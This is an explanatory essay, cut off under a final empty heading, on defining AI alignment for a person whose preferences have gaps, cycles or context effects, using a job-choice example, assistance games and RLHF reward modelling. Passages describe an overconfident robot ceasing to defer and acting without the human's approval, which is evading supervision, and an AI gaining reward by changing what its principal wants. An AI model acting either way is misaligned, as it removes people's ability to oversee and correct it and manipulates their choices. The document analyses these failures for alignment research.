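# Defining AI alignment for a person without a coherent utility function

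## The standard definition and what it assumes about the person

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in accordance with what people prefer, value or intend. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they deal with AI systems, gives roughly this as the common understanding of the term. In 1960, before the field existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. For example, rewarding a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt gives it the wrong purpose, because it can maximize its reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with both Wiener's warning and the robot example.

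Under the simplest definition, an AI that serves a single person, its principal, is aligned if it always takes the action that maximizes the expected value of the principal's utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this thesis "single-principal alignment as preference matching" and count it among four assumptions behind most work on alignment. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when an AI serves many people, impossibility theorems from voting theory apply and people may have reason to mislead the AI about what they want.

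For one person, the standard definition is attractive because it gives an answer for every choice, including risky ones, and lets the person decide what they want. But it only works if the person has a utility function, which is a stronger condition than it sounds.

### Preference, utility and the four axioms

Most philosophers and decision theorists use "prefer" to mean judging one option more desirable or more worthy of choice than another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers the option with the higher expected number. The numbers represent the person's preferences and need not measure pleasure or welfare.

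The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, uses three holidays to show how to derive numerical utilities from preferences. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. We then offer her a lottery between those two cities and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The expected utility of any lottery is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

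John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person's preferences must satisfy four axioms for this procedure to succeed.

- Completeness: of any two options, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
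- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when the same chance of some third outcome C is mixed into both.

Continuity implies that a risk of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking if the chance is small enough. Many people reject this when the outcome is their own death and the gain is ten dollars. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

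The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous puzzle about the Independence axiom. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. The second choice replaces a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the lottery with the $2,500 prize. This switch violates Independence because both options changed in the same way.

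The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as maximizing its expected value. That function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. If her preferences violate any axiom, no such function exists. Completeness and Transitivity are the most basic axioms because they are needed even when no lotteries are involved. We can assign numbers that reproduce her ranking of a finite set of sure options if and only if that ranking is complete and transitive.

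### Mara's next job

Mara asks an AI to arrange her next job. She cares about pay and freedom, and each job has a score for both. Job P scores 6 for pay and 2 for freedom, written (6,2). Job P+ is the same job with better pay, (7,2). Job Q, (3,5), pays less than either but offers much more freedom.

Mara finds any weight *w* on pay from 0.3 to 0.7 acceptable, with 1 − *w* on freedom, and thinks none of them uniquely right. Fixing *w* would give each post a single value: 4*w* + 2 for P, 5*w* + 2 for P+ and 5 − 2*w* for Q. She prefers one post to another only if it has the higher value at every weight in that range.

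| Post | (pay, freedom) | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.45 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6,2) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| P+ | (7,2) | 3.5 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Q | (3,5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

P+ beats P at every weight, so Mara prefers P+ to P. P beats Q only when the weight on pay is above 0.5, and P+ beats Q only when it is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Both thresholds fall inside her range, so she ranks neither P nor P+ against Q.

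Mara has a preferential gap between P and Q, meaning that she prefers neither option but they are not equally good either. If she were indifferent, they would be exactly equally good, and any small improvement to one would settle the choice. A person with a fixed weight of 0.5 is indifferent, since both options score 4, and a raise that turns P into P+ leads that person to choose it over Q. Mara gets the same raise and still cannot say which she prefers. Completeness rules out gaps like hers, though it permits indifference.

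The example also shows why no utility function fits her. She does not prefer P to Q or Q to P, so a utility function would have to give them equal numbers. She prefers P+ to P, so it would have to give P+ a higher number than P, and therefore a higher number than Q. That would mean she prefers P+ to Q, but she does not.

Mara will take some job in the end, but she may not prefer it to the others. Economists who equate preference with choice would say that she does. Under their definition, Completeness holds automatically, because a person who must choose will choose. But the AI then learns little from knowing that Mara "prefers" a job. If she takes P over Q on one day and Q over P+ on another, these economists must say either that her preferences changed or that they conflict with her wish for more pay, when she may have had no view and just picked.

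Mara may not be doing anything wrong, either. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgments a person has but doesn't require her to have one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists add that it must be possible to fill in the missing judgments without breaking the other axioms. Mara meets this condition because she could adopt any single weight in her range and become an orthodox utility maximizer, though she has no reason to choose one weight over another.

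### Which words of the definition lose their meaning

The description "maximize the expected value of the principal's utility function" can fail to identify any objective, and how it fails depends on what is unusual about the person.

Mara's preferences fit a whole family of utility functions, one for each weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so the definition can't refer to "the" utility function in her case. All of them rank P+ above P, but they differ on where Q ranks, and nothing about Mara makes one of them hers. An AI that picks one anyway adds something to her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example close to Mara's situation: a system might steer people into particular careers because its design ranks those careers best, although the people had not yet formed a preference among careers.

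If a person's preferences run in a circle, no utility function can represent them. Consider a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed and prefers B, compares B and C on safety and prefers C, then compares C and A on looks and prefers A. A utility function would have to give B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which is impossible. None of the three cars is the best either, since for each one there is another she prefers. The classic argument that such a person is irrational is the money pump. Starting with A, she trades it for B and B for C, then pays a little to swap C for A, and ends up with the car she started with and less money. Even if this argument shows that she ought to have different preferences, an AI that works for her today has no best option to aim for.

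Preferences that depend on context cause a different problem for the definition. Suppose someone gives pay a weight of 0.7 when a recruiter opens with salaries and 0.3 when the recruiter opens with working hours. His preferences within each conversation may satisfy all four axioms, which would give him a utility function for that conversation, but he has no utility function independent of the conversation. This matters if the AI opens the conversation, because its choice of words then determines which function it will maximize.

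The philosopher John Broome responds to such cases by including whatever matters about the context in the description of the option. "Q, after talk of salaries" and "Q, after talk of hours" then count as two different options, and the inconsistency disappears. Steele and Stefánsson recognize that if this is done freely, any pattern of choice becomes consistent under a suitable description, and the theory no longer rules anything out. An AI would also still need to know which conversation to have.

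The standard definition is still useful for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that when people buy groceries, plan a trip or solve homework problems, they are often willing to trade their values off against each other until they can rank every option. A utility function is a reasonable description of the person in those cases. It is harder to describe someone this way when they are choosing a career, or when an assistant acts across many parts of their life.

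### Where the assumption sits in practice

The most careful formal version of the standard definition is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches the human act. The robot's objective is to produce reward for the human, not to adopt the human's tastes. If a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should make coffee for them rather than want coffee itself.

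In their worked example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the human's reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus 1 − θ times the number of staples. If the robot must act without further evidence, it does best by treating its average estimate of θ as the true value. It makes only paperclips if that average is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

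Mara's scores have the same form, with pay in place of paperclips and freedom in place of staples, but the similarity is misleading. The range of values for θ in the office example describes the robot's ignorance, which better evidence would reduce, while Mara's range from 0.3 to 0.7 describes her actual preferences. Suppose a robot treated her range as its own uncertainty and considered every weight in it equally likely. It would use the average weight of 0.5, score P and Q at 4 each and P+ at 4.5, and conclude that she prefers P+ to Q. It would also keep looking for evidence of a true weight that doesn't exist.

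In the assistance game, the AI is uncertain which utility function the person has, but the game assumes that she has one and knows it. This assumption is still in use. For example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a version of the game in which the robot may act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can then let it proceed or switch it off. Earlier analysis had shown that a robot has less reason to defer when it is very sure what the human wants and takes her to be irrational. The paper proves that a human who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose at random and reverse herself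 the next time. Together, these results mean that an overconfident robot could treat a gap in Mara's preferences as grounds for deciding without her. The paper's remedy is to drop the assumption of Completeness.

Language model training uses the same forced choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts those picks, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Benavoli and colleagues observe that annotators usually have no way to report that two answers are incomparable.

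Researchers allow for human error but still assume a utility function. The usual model of choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect maximization. The model treats every inconsistency as noise around an underlying *U*, even though a person with no utility function can produce the same data as a person who has one and makes random errors.

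RLHF can be judged separately from the standard definition, because RLHF is a training method and a definition of alignment states what would count as success, whatever method produced it. A developer could use RLHF in pursuit of some other definition, and someone who accepts the standard definition could think RLHF a poor way to meet it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that annotators mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows its instructions. A reward model trained on such answers may be a decent guide to that one quality without being anybody's utility function.

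A third claim often accompanies these two. Many alignment researchers have predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as maximizers of expected utility. They reason that agents with incoherent preferences can be exploited. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this prediction. They cite replies by Elliott Thornley and by Petersen, who argue that an agent with incomplete preferences avoids exploitation if it never accepts something worse than what it has already turned down. If the prediction were right, it would have some bearing on the definition, since an AI that acts on human values would eventually have to represent them as a single function. But the prediction is about the AI's preferences, so it can't be used to determine which function would be Mara's.

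### Five tests for a definition

A definition of alignment that covers Mara cannot rely on her having a utility function. There are several candidates to replace the utility function, and we can compare them using five questions.

1. Is it decisive? The AI has to do something, and if it hesitates until both offers lapse, it has settled Mara's future anyway.
2. Is it faithful to clear preferences? Mara wants P+ rather than P at every weight she accepts, and an AI that may hand her P when P+ is available serves her worse than she would serve herself.
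3. Is it consistent over a series of choices? An AI could move Mara from P+ to Q and later from Q to P, each time between posts she does not rank, and leave her in the first job at lower pay.
4. Is it free of rewards for changing the person? An AI that earns credit for satisfied preferences can earn it by altering what Mara wants, and, as *Constructive Alignment* argues, a measure of satisfaction alone cannot tell that apart from respect for her agency.
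5. Can the person check it? Mara can correct or dismiss the AI only if she is able to tell, from what she can see and understand, whether it has kept to the definition.

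## How to find out which assumption fails

Preferential gaps, circular preferences and context-dependence call for different remedies, but they are easy to confuse in a record of choices. Suppose Mara must choose between each pair of three jobs, P, P+ and Q. She picks P+ over P because she prefers it. She has no view on how Q compares with P or P+, so she tosses a coin for each of those pairs. There is a one in four chance that she ends up picking P over Q and Q over P+, which makes her record look circular even though her only preference is for P+ over P. It therefore makes sense to look for gaps first, and to let the person decline to answer while doing so.

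### Gaps: the small-improvement test

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sets out the traditional test for a gap. Applied to Mara, it has three steps.

1. Ask her to compare P and Q, and allow her to say that she prefers neither.
2. Improve P slightly and check that she prefers the new version, P+, to the old one.
3. Ask her to compare P+ and Q. If she was indifferent between P and Q, she will now choose P+. If she still has no preference, she has a gap.

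The second step matters because a raise too small for Mara to notice or care about would leave the third answer unchanged for a trivial reason.

We can also measure the gap's width by keeping freedom at 2 and varying the pay. A job with pay *x* beats Q at every weight Mara accepts only if *x* is above 10, and loses to Q at every weight only if *x* is below about 4.3. Anywhere in between, she has no preference. A person with a fixed weight of 0.5 is indifferent when the pay is exactly 6 and has a clear preference at any other pay. Indifference therefore occurs at a single level of pay, while a gap covers a range whose ends an AI can find with a few questions.

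The test assumes that preferences are transitive. Someone with complete but intransitive preferences could answer exactly as Mara does, holding that P equals Q, that P+ is better than P, and that P+ also equals Q. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* therefore objects that the test counts against Completeness only for someone who already has a reason to give up Completeness before Transitivity. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness. The standard definition fails on either reading, since a utility function needs both axioms. To find out which one has failed, the AI can ask Mara whether she considers the two jobs equally good or can't rank them.

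The AI has to ask her because the features of the jobs don't contain the answer. Wang considers a common technique called Pareto optimization, which discards every option that another option matches or beats on all objectives and beats on at least one. It keeps both P+ and Q, but it would also keep both for a person who found them equal or strongly preferred one. The other common technique, adding up the objectives using fixed weights, always produces a ranking or a tie, so it cannot represent a gap.

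### How common gaps are

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, built an experiment on the difference between a point and a range. Each participant made 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 if the ball drawn was their chosen colour. Urn A held a known mix that went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while urn B held an unknown mix that stayed the same. For each choice, participants could instead say they were indifferent, and a random device then picked the urn.

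Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent between the urns in at most one row, where urn A's known odds match what she thinks urn B is worth. But a person who finds any chance between 33% and 47% credible for urn B may be unable to rank the urns when urn A offers a 35%, 40% or 45% chance.

The experiment had 55 participants, but the analysis dropped 20 who made a plainly inferior choice in the first or last row. Of the remaining 35, 48% chose the indifference option more than once, and most of those did so in consecutive rows. A control experiment replaced urn B with a sure €7.50, and 90% of the participants analysed in it chose indifference at most once. If carelessness or an inability to notice small differences had caused the original pattern, the same pattern should have appeared in the control. A third group played for €20 on urn B and €15 on urn A. Their indifferent answers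 moved to rows with better odds on urn A, as expected if each participant had a range of beliefs about urn B.

These samples are small, and some people may choose the indifference option because they want a coin toss to decide. A person with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds can prefer a coin toss between the urns to either urn. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the work, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. About half of all participants again showed the pattern. Of these, about half behaved as expected if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they wanted to randomize, and the rest fitted both explanations. So for roughly a quarter of all participants, the behaviour points to incompleteness alone.

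Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided the coin toss. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, and could answer that the first was better, that the second was better, that they ranked exactly the same, or "I don't know".

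The payment rule put people in a position similar to that of someone whose AI learns from her answers. An algorithm estimated each person's tastes from the comparisons and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them in a question they never saw. It ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that response when they did not want the algorithm to learn from their answer.

In this experiment, 39% of people reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Among the people who reported any, they made up about 7% of comparisons. The most undecided participant reported gaps in 17 of 50 questions.

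Several checks suggest that people used "I don't know" and "exactly the same" to mean different things. When the two gambles were identical, 93% of people ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. People also tended to answer "exactly the same" when the gambles were similar and "I don't know" when they were dissimilar. Mara's case fits this pattern, since P and Q differ a lot in both pay and freedom.

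Nielsen and Rigotti also examined whether gaps come from uncertainty about the facts. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When they told new groups the exact probability, 37% still reported one. Most of these gaps therefore seem to be about how much risk people want to take, which knowing more about the odds would not settle. In the urn experiment, by contrast, people had gaps mainly because they didn't know what urn B contained. Mara's gap is about values, since she already knows what each job pays and how much freedom it offers.

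Other methods give figures in a similar range or higher. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which 35% of people paid a small fee to put off choosing between headsets. They also report that Agranov and Ortoleva found that 50% to 75% of people randomized in a way that fits imprecise preferences, though some of those people may just like to randomize. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) finds that transitive but incomplete preferences are a better explanation than utility maximization for the behavior of most people who put off choices.

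The test can mislead in both directions. Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments from 200 further participants, and 36% then said they could not rank two gambles that differed only in a hidden amount. About half said the same when the payments appeared as deliberately complicated formulas. "I don't know" can therefore mean that the person lacks a fact or has given up on the arithmetic, and tired people may use it to get through a long list. An AI should supply the missing fact, simplify the question and ask again another day before it concludes that Mara's values have a gap. Forcing her to answer hides gaps, because she will name a job if she has to.

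A real gap leaves the standard definition without a verdict on that pair.

### Cycles: the sum-to-2 test

To find a cycle, we need to ask the same person about each pair many times, with other questions in between so that she doesn't repeat a remembered answer. Suppose she chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 80% of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle. Her preferences could really be cyclic, or she could be switching between transitive rankings.

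Adding the three probabilities can rule out the second explanation. Any strict ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together are circular. If she holds some transitive ranking every time she answers, and how often she holds each one does not depend on which pair comes up, the probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1, so switching between transitive rankings in this way cannot explain her choices. A circular pattern contributes 3 to the sum and a transitive ranking at most 2, so her preferences must be circular at least a tenth of the time.

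The majority choices alone would not have shown this. Someone might spend a third of her time with each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. She would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices are circular, but the probabilities sum to exactly 2 and she never has a circular preference. Mara also passes when she settles her unranked pairs by coin toss. Her probabilities are 1 for P+ over P, ½ for P over Q and ½ for Q over P+, which also sum to 2.

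The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The chances of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so he expected people to choose the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so he expected people to choose the better odds in that pair. Tversky screened 18 students, kept eight who seemed likely to behave this way, and showed them each pair 20 times. For several of them, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed a cycle.

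In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a stricter test and found a statistically significant violation in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue against looking for circular majority choices, since switching between transitive rankings can produce them. They re-examined Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings. With up to five options, such a mixture exists exactly when every set of three passes the sum test in both directions around the circle, so the test is well suited to Tversky's five gambles.

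The dispute continues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications supported Tversky, while more recent work casts doubt on the strength of the evidence from his gambling task. Even some critics of Regenwetter and colleagues' method agree that the case against transitivity is weak. Tversky also chose his gambles and participants to make cycles likely, so his results are weak evidence of how common cycles are elsewhere. On this evidence, an AI designer should expect gaps more often than stable cycles.

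The sum test needs a lot of data. The figures 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 prove a cycle only if they are her true probabilities. If they are estimates from 20 answers per pair, as many as Tversky collected, their sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so an excess of 0.1 over 2 is very weak evidence of a cycle. Putting the sum two standard errors above 2 would take around 240 independent answers per pair, and few people would stay attentive for that long.

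Errors can also create a false cycle when one pair is harder to judge than the others. Suppose a person always ranks A above B and B above C, but slips on 5% of the questions about each of these pairs and on 20% of the questions about A and C. She chooses A over B with probability 0.95, B over C with probability 0.95, and C over A with probability 0.2, which sum to 2.1. So we need to estimate how often she contradicts herself on each pair when nothing has changed. A low sum doesn't rule out cycles either. Someone whose preferences cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the other half has a sum of only 1.5.

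Forced answers make it even harder to tell cycles from gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti allowed people only two possible answers about each pair of gambles, 4.0% of the choices violated transitivity. When the same people compared the same gambles but could decline to rank a pair, the rate among strict preferences was 1.7%, or 3.3% if we also count violations that involve a stated indifference. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or unrankable, but so did 22% of the transitive comparisons. Gaps and ties explain some of the apparent cycles, but many remain even when people can decline to rank a pair.

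If a cycle remains after these checks, the standard definition gives contradictory verdicts. If an AI follows those verdicts one pair at a time, its final choice will depend on where it starts and when it stops.

### Context: same options, different setting

The test for context-dependence keeps the options and the facts fixed and changes only the setting. An AI could ask the job-seeker whose weights depend on the conversation to choose between P and Q several times after talk of salaries and several times after talk of working hours, in random order. He chooses P when his weight on pay is 0.7 and Q when it is 0.3. The AI must also check how often he reverses himself when the setting stays the same, because only reversals beyond that baseline count as an effect of context.

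Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment shows why the baseline matters. The number of permitted answers is itself a context, and they compared what people said when allowed four answers with what they said when allowed only two. In 14% of the cases where someone stated a strict preference in the four-answer format, they chose the other gamble in the two-answer format. Nearly everyone did this at least once. The reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that many people have gaps in their preferences that they are not aware of, and on that reading 98% of their participants have incomplete preferences.

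That figure is much less secure than the finding that 39% reported a gap directly. Nearly all the pairs appeared only once in each format, so we cannot tell how many answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same. Independent errors on just under 8% of answers would alone produce a reversal rate of 14%. That error rate is plausible, because even when one gamble paid more whatever happened, people failed to state a preference for it in 11% of cases.

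Another test adds an inferior option. Suppose a recruiter shows Mara a third job, D, which scores 5 for pay and 1 for freedom. P is better than D on both, while Q offers less pay than D but much more freedom. If a person has a utility function, D should not affect their choice between P and Q. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this is true even if the person chooses with Boltzmann noise, because the ratio between the chances of choosing P and Q stays the same whatever else is available.

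In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding an inferior option of this kind raised the share of people who picked the option that clearly beat it, which would be P in Mara's case. Replications have given mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when numbers described the products, but usually failed to find it when people saw pictures or experienced the products. An AI that presents jobs as a table of scores is closer to the conditions in which the effect appeared.

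Some apparent context effects are reasonable responses to information. If a recruiter opens by talking about long hours, the job-seeker may infer that the firm expects them, and Mara may infer from the presence of D that P pays unusually well for its type. The AI should state such facts in every setting before it compares the answers. Fatigue can also look like a context effect if one setting always comes last.

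It also matters whether the context changes a preference or only affects a choice between unranked options. If Mara says beforehand that she can't rank P and Q, and then takes P when D is on the list, her choice doesn't contradict any of her preferences. The job-seeker's case is different because he sincerely states opposite preferences in the two conversations.

When the preference itself changes between contexts, the standard definition gives a separate answer in each context about whether the AI is aligned. Whoever sets the context, which may be the AI, therefore determines which answer applies.

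### Running the tests on feedback used to train AI

Developers who train language models on human comparisons could apply the same tests to their annotators, but they would need more than one forced answer per pair. They would need to let annotators decline to choose to find gaps, collect repeated answers from the same person to find cycles, and present the same pair in more than one setting to find context effects. Pooled answers can also show a cycle that no annotator has, because people with different transitive rankings can together produce a circular majority.

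A larger data set of the same kind would not solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about systems that try to learn a person's biases and preferences together from her behaviour. Even if such a system favours simpler explanations, it cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that the person systematically chooses what she likes least. The system needs a further assumption about how choices relate to preferences, or another kind of evidence, such as what the person says about her own uncertainty.

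Nielsen and Rigotti's four-answer format is one easy way to collect that evidence. Developers could combine it with a few repeated pairs for each annotator, and swap the order of the two texts. The benefit may be small for simple questions. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well for gambles like theirs, where only about 3% of comparisons produced a gap. But two long answers from a language model can differ in accuracy, tone, detail and caution at once. People in the gambling experiment reported gaps more often when the options were far apart or hard to work out, so forced choices between such answers may well hide more gaps.

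## Repairing the preferences so that a utility function fits

One response to gaps, cycles and context effects is to keep the standard definition and repair the preferences. The AI looks for the coherent set of preferences that comes closest to what the person says and does, then maximizes the utility function that represents that set. Developers who fit a reward model to human comparisons already do something like this, although they may think of it as filtering out noise.

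### Fitting scores to forced choices

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Boltzmann model of choice to two options at a time. It gives every option a score *U*, and the probability that the person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(*U*(A)) / [exp(*U*(A)) + exp(*U*(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*U*(A) − *U*(B)])).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than its rival wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. The parameter β drops out because choices reveal only the product of β and utility. Someone with strong preferences who concentrates poorly leaves the same record of choices as someone with mild preferences who concentrates well.

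Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several attractions of Boltzmann models. The Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy among distributions that match certain features of the observed behaviour, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond those features. It can also describe an agent that has to spend energy to find out which option is best. But other models of a noisy chooser are just as plausible. In a random-utility model, for instance, a random error shifts the utility of each option, and the person picks whichever then looks best.

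Suppose an AI asks Mara about each pair of jobs 100 times and makes her pick one every time. She picks P+ over P 99 times and picks P once by mistake. She has no view on P against Q or on P+ against Q, so her picks split evenly for both pairs.

To fit the model, we choose the scores that make these answers most likely. For Bradley–Terry, those are the scores at which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. P+ has 99 + 50 = 149 wins, Q has 50 + 50 = 100, and P has 1 + 50 = 51. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set Q's score at 0. P+ is as far above Q in wins as P is below it, so P+ gets a score of *d* and P a score of −*d*. P+ then has the right number of wins if

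1 / (1 + exp(−2*d*)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) = 1.49.

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.74, which gives the following predictions.

| Pair | Mara's forced answers | Prediction of the best fit | Choice of an AI that maximizes the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P+ over P | 99% | 81% | always P+ |
| P+ over Q | 50% | 68% | always P+ |
| Q over P | 50% | 68% | always Q |

Q would need the same score as both P and P+ to match Mara's even splits, which is the contradiction that ruled out a utility function for her. The fitted function puts Q's score between the other two, which makes the contradiction look like ordinary statistical error, but asking her a million more questions would not change the 68%.

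The AI has therefore invented a ranking of Q. It will choose P+ over Q every time, although Mara doesn't prefer P+ to Q and picked it only half the time. The AI has also invented a strength of preference. Because Q's score is exactly halfway between those of P and P+, the AI would trade Q for any lottery that gives a better than even chance of P+ and otherwise gives P. Mara doesn't rank Q against such a lottery either.

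The size of the invented preference also depends on how often the AI asked each question, even though the distribution of her answers to each one stays the same. If the AI asked about P and Q ten times as often as about each other pair, the best fit would predict that she chooses P+ over Q 74% of the time. If it instead asked about P+ and Q ten times as often, the prediction would be 52%.

The repaired ranking at least keeps Mara's one clear preference, for P+ over P. Repair does more damage when the original preferences form a cycle. The person from the sum test picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 80%. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the number of wins, so B and C tie for first place and A comes last. The AI will give her B rather than A, although she usually picks A over B.

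Averaging a person's answers can hide context effects. The job-seeker prefers P after talk of salaries and Q after talk of hours. If half of his answers come from each conversation, P and Q get equal scores. The AI then concludes that he is indifferent between them, although he has a preference in each conversation.

### Forced choice and the AI's willingness to defer

A repaired utility function can also affect whether an AI leaves a decision to the person. Benavoli and colleagues study this by treating the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player with private information sends a message to another, who acts on it.

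The human's message is a set of choices between options, which the robot uses to compute a probability distribution over her possible utility functions by Bayes' rule. As before, the robot can then carry out its proposal, keep the status quo, or defer to her. An earlier version of the game by Wängberg and colleagues represented an irrational human as someone who minimizes her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues consider that unrealistic, so in their main model the human tries to pick the better option, but a random error affects how good each one looks to her.

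If she makes no errors, the robot can't do better by acting alone than by deferring to her, because she always picks the better of the two options. If she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring can only make things worse, because the robot already knows the better option and she will sometimes pick the other one.

When she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer to her depends on the numbers. Suppose the robot thinks its proposal is equally likely to be 1 unit better than the status quo or half a unit worse. Acting at once is worth 0.25 on average. Deferring to someone who never errs is worth 0.5, and deferring to someone with an error rate of *e* is worth 0.5 − 0.75*e*. The robot should therefore defer as long as her error rate is below one third.

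Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Three robots that kept approximate probability distributions made similar decisions to one another. The paper concludes that even a rough representation of uncertainty is much better than none.

To prove that forced answers make gaps look like errors, the paper models a fully rational person who has two utility functions and, when she has to choose between options she can't compare, combines them with a weight that varies around some intended value. If the variation is small, the probability that she picks *x* over *y* is approximately

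Φ([*V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*)] / [τ × |*d*₁ − *d*₂|]).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *V* is the value of an option at her intended weight, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between *x* and *y* on the two utilities. The formula has the same form as the one for a person who makes random errors, except that the amount of noise depends on the pair.

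Applying this to Mara would mean giving her an intended weight on pay, say 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She would then pick P+ over P almost always, P over Q half the time, and P+ over Q about 76% of the time. The apparent noise is seven times as large for P+ and Q as for P+ and P. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern because it assumes the same noise for every pair. A model that let the noise vary between pairs could use the variation as a warning that some comparisons involve a trade-off.

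The mechanism favors repair, because a person with an intended weight already has something close to a utility function. Mara has no such weight. Benavoli and colleagues say the same problem arises under other mechanisms, and coin tosses like Mara's are a simple case.

Suppose Mara now has job Q, and a robot that is certain of the fitted scores is considering moving her to P+. Acting at once is worth 0.74 and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot expects her to accept P+ 68% of the time, so deferring is worth about 0.50, and it moves her without asking. The paper's conclusion that such a robot always evades supervision applies only when the robot has no uncertainty. But uncertainty may not be enough to protect her. A robot that treated her coin tosses as errors would give her an error rate of one half on such pairs, and in the earlier example it would stop deferring at an error rate of one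 third.

### What dropping Completeness restores

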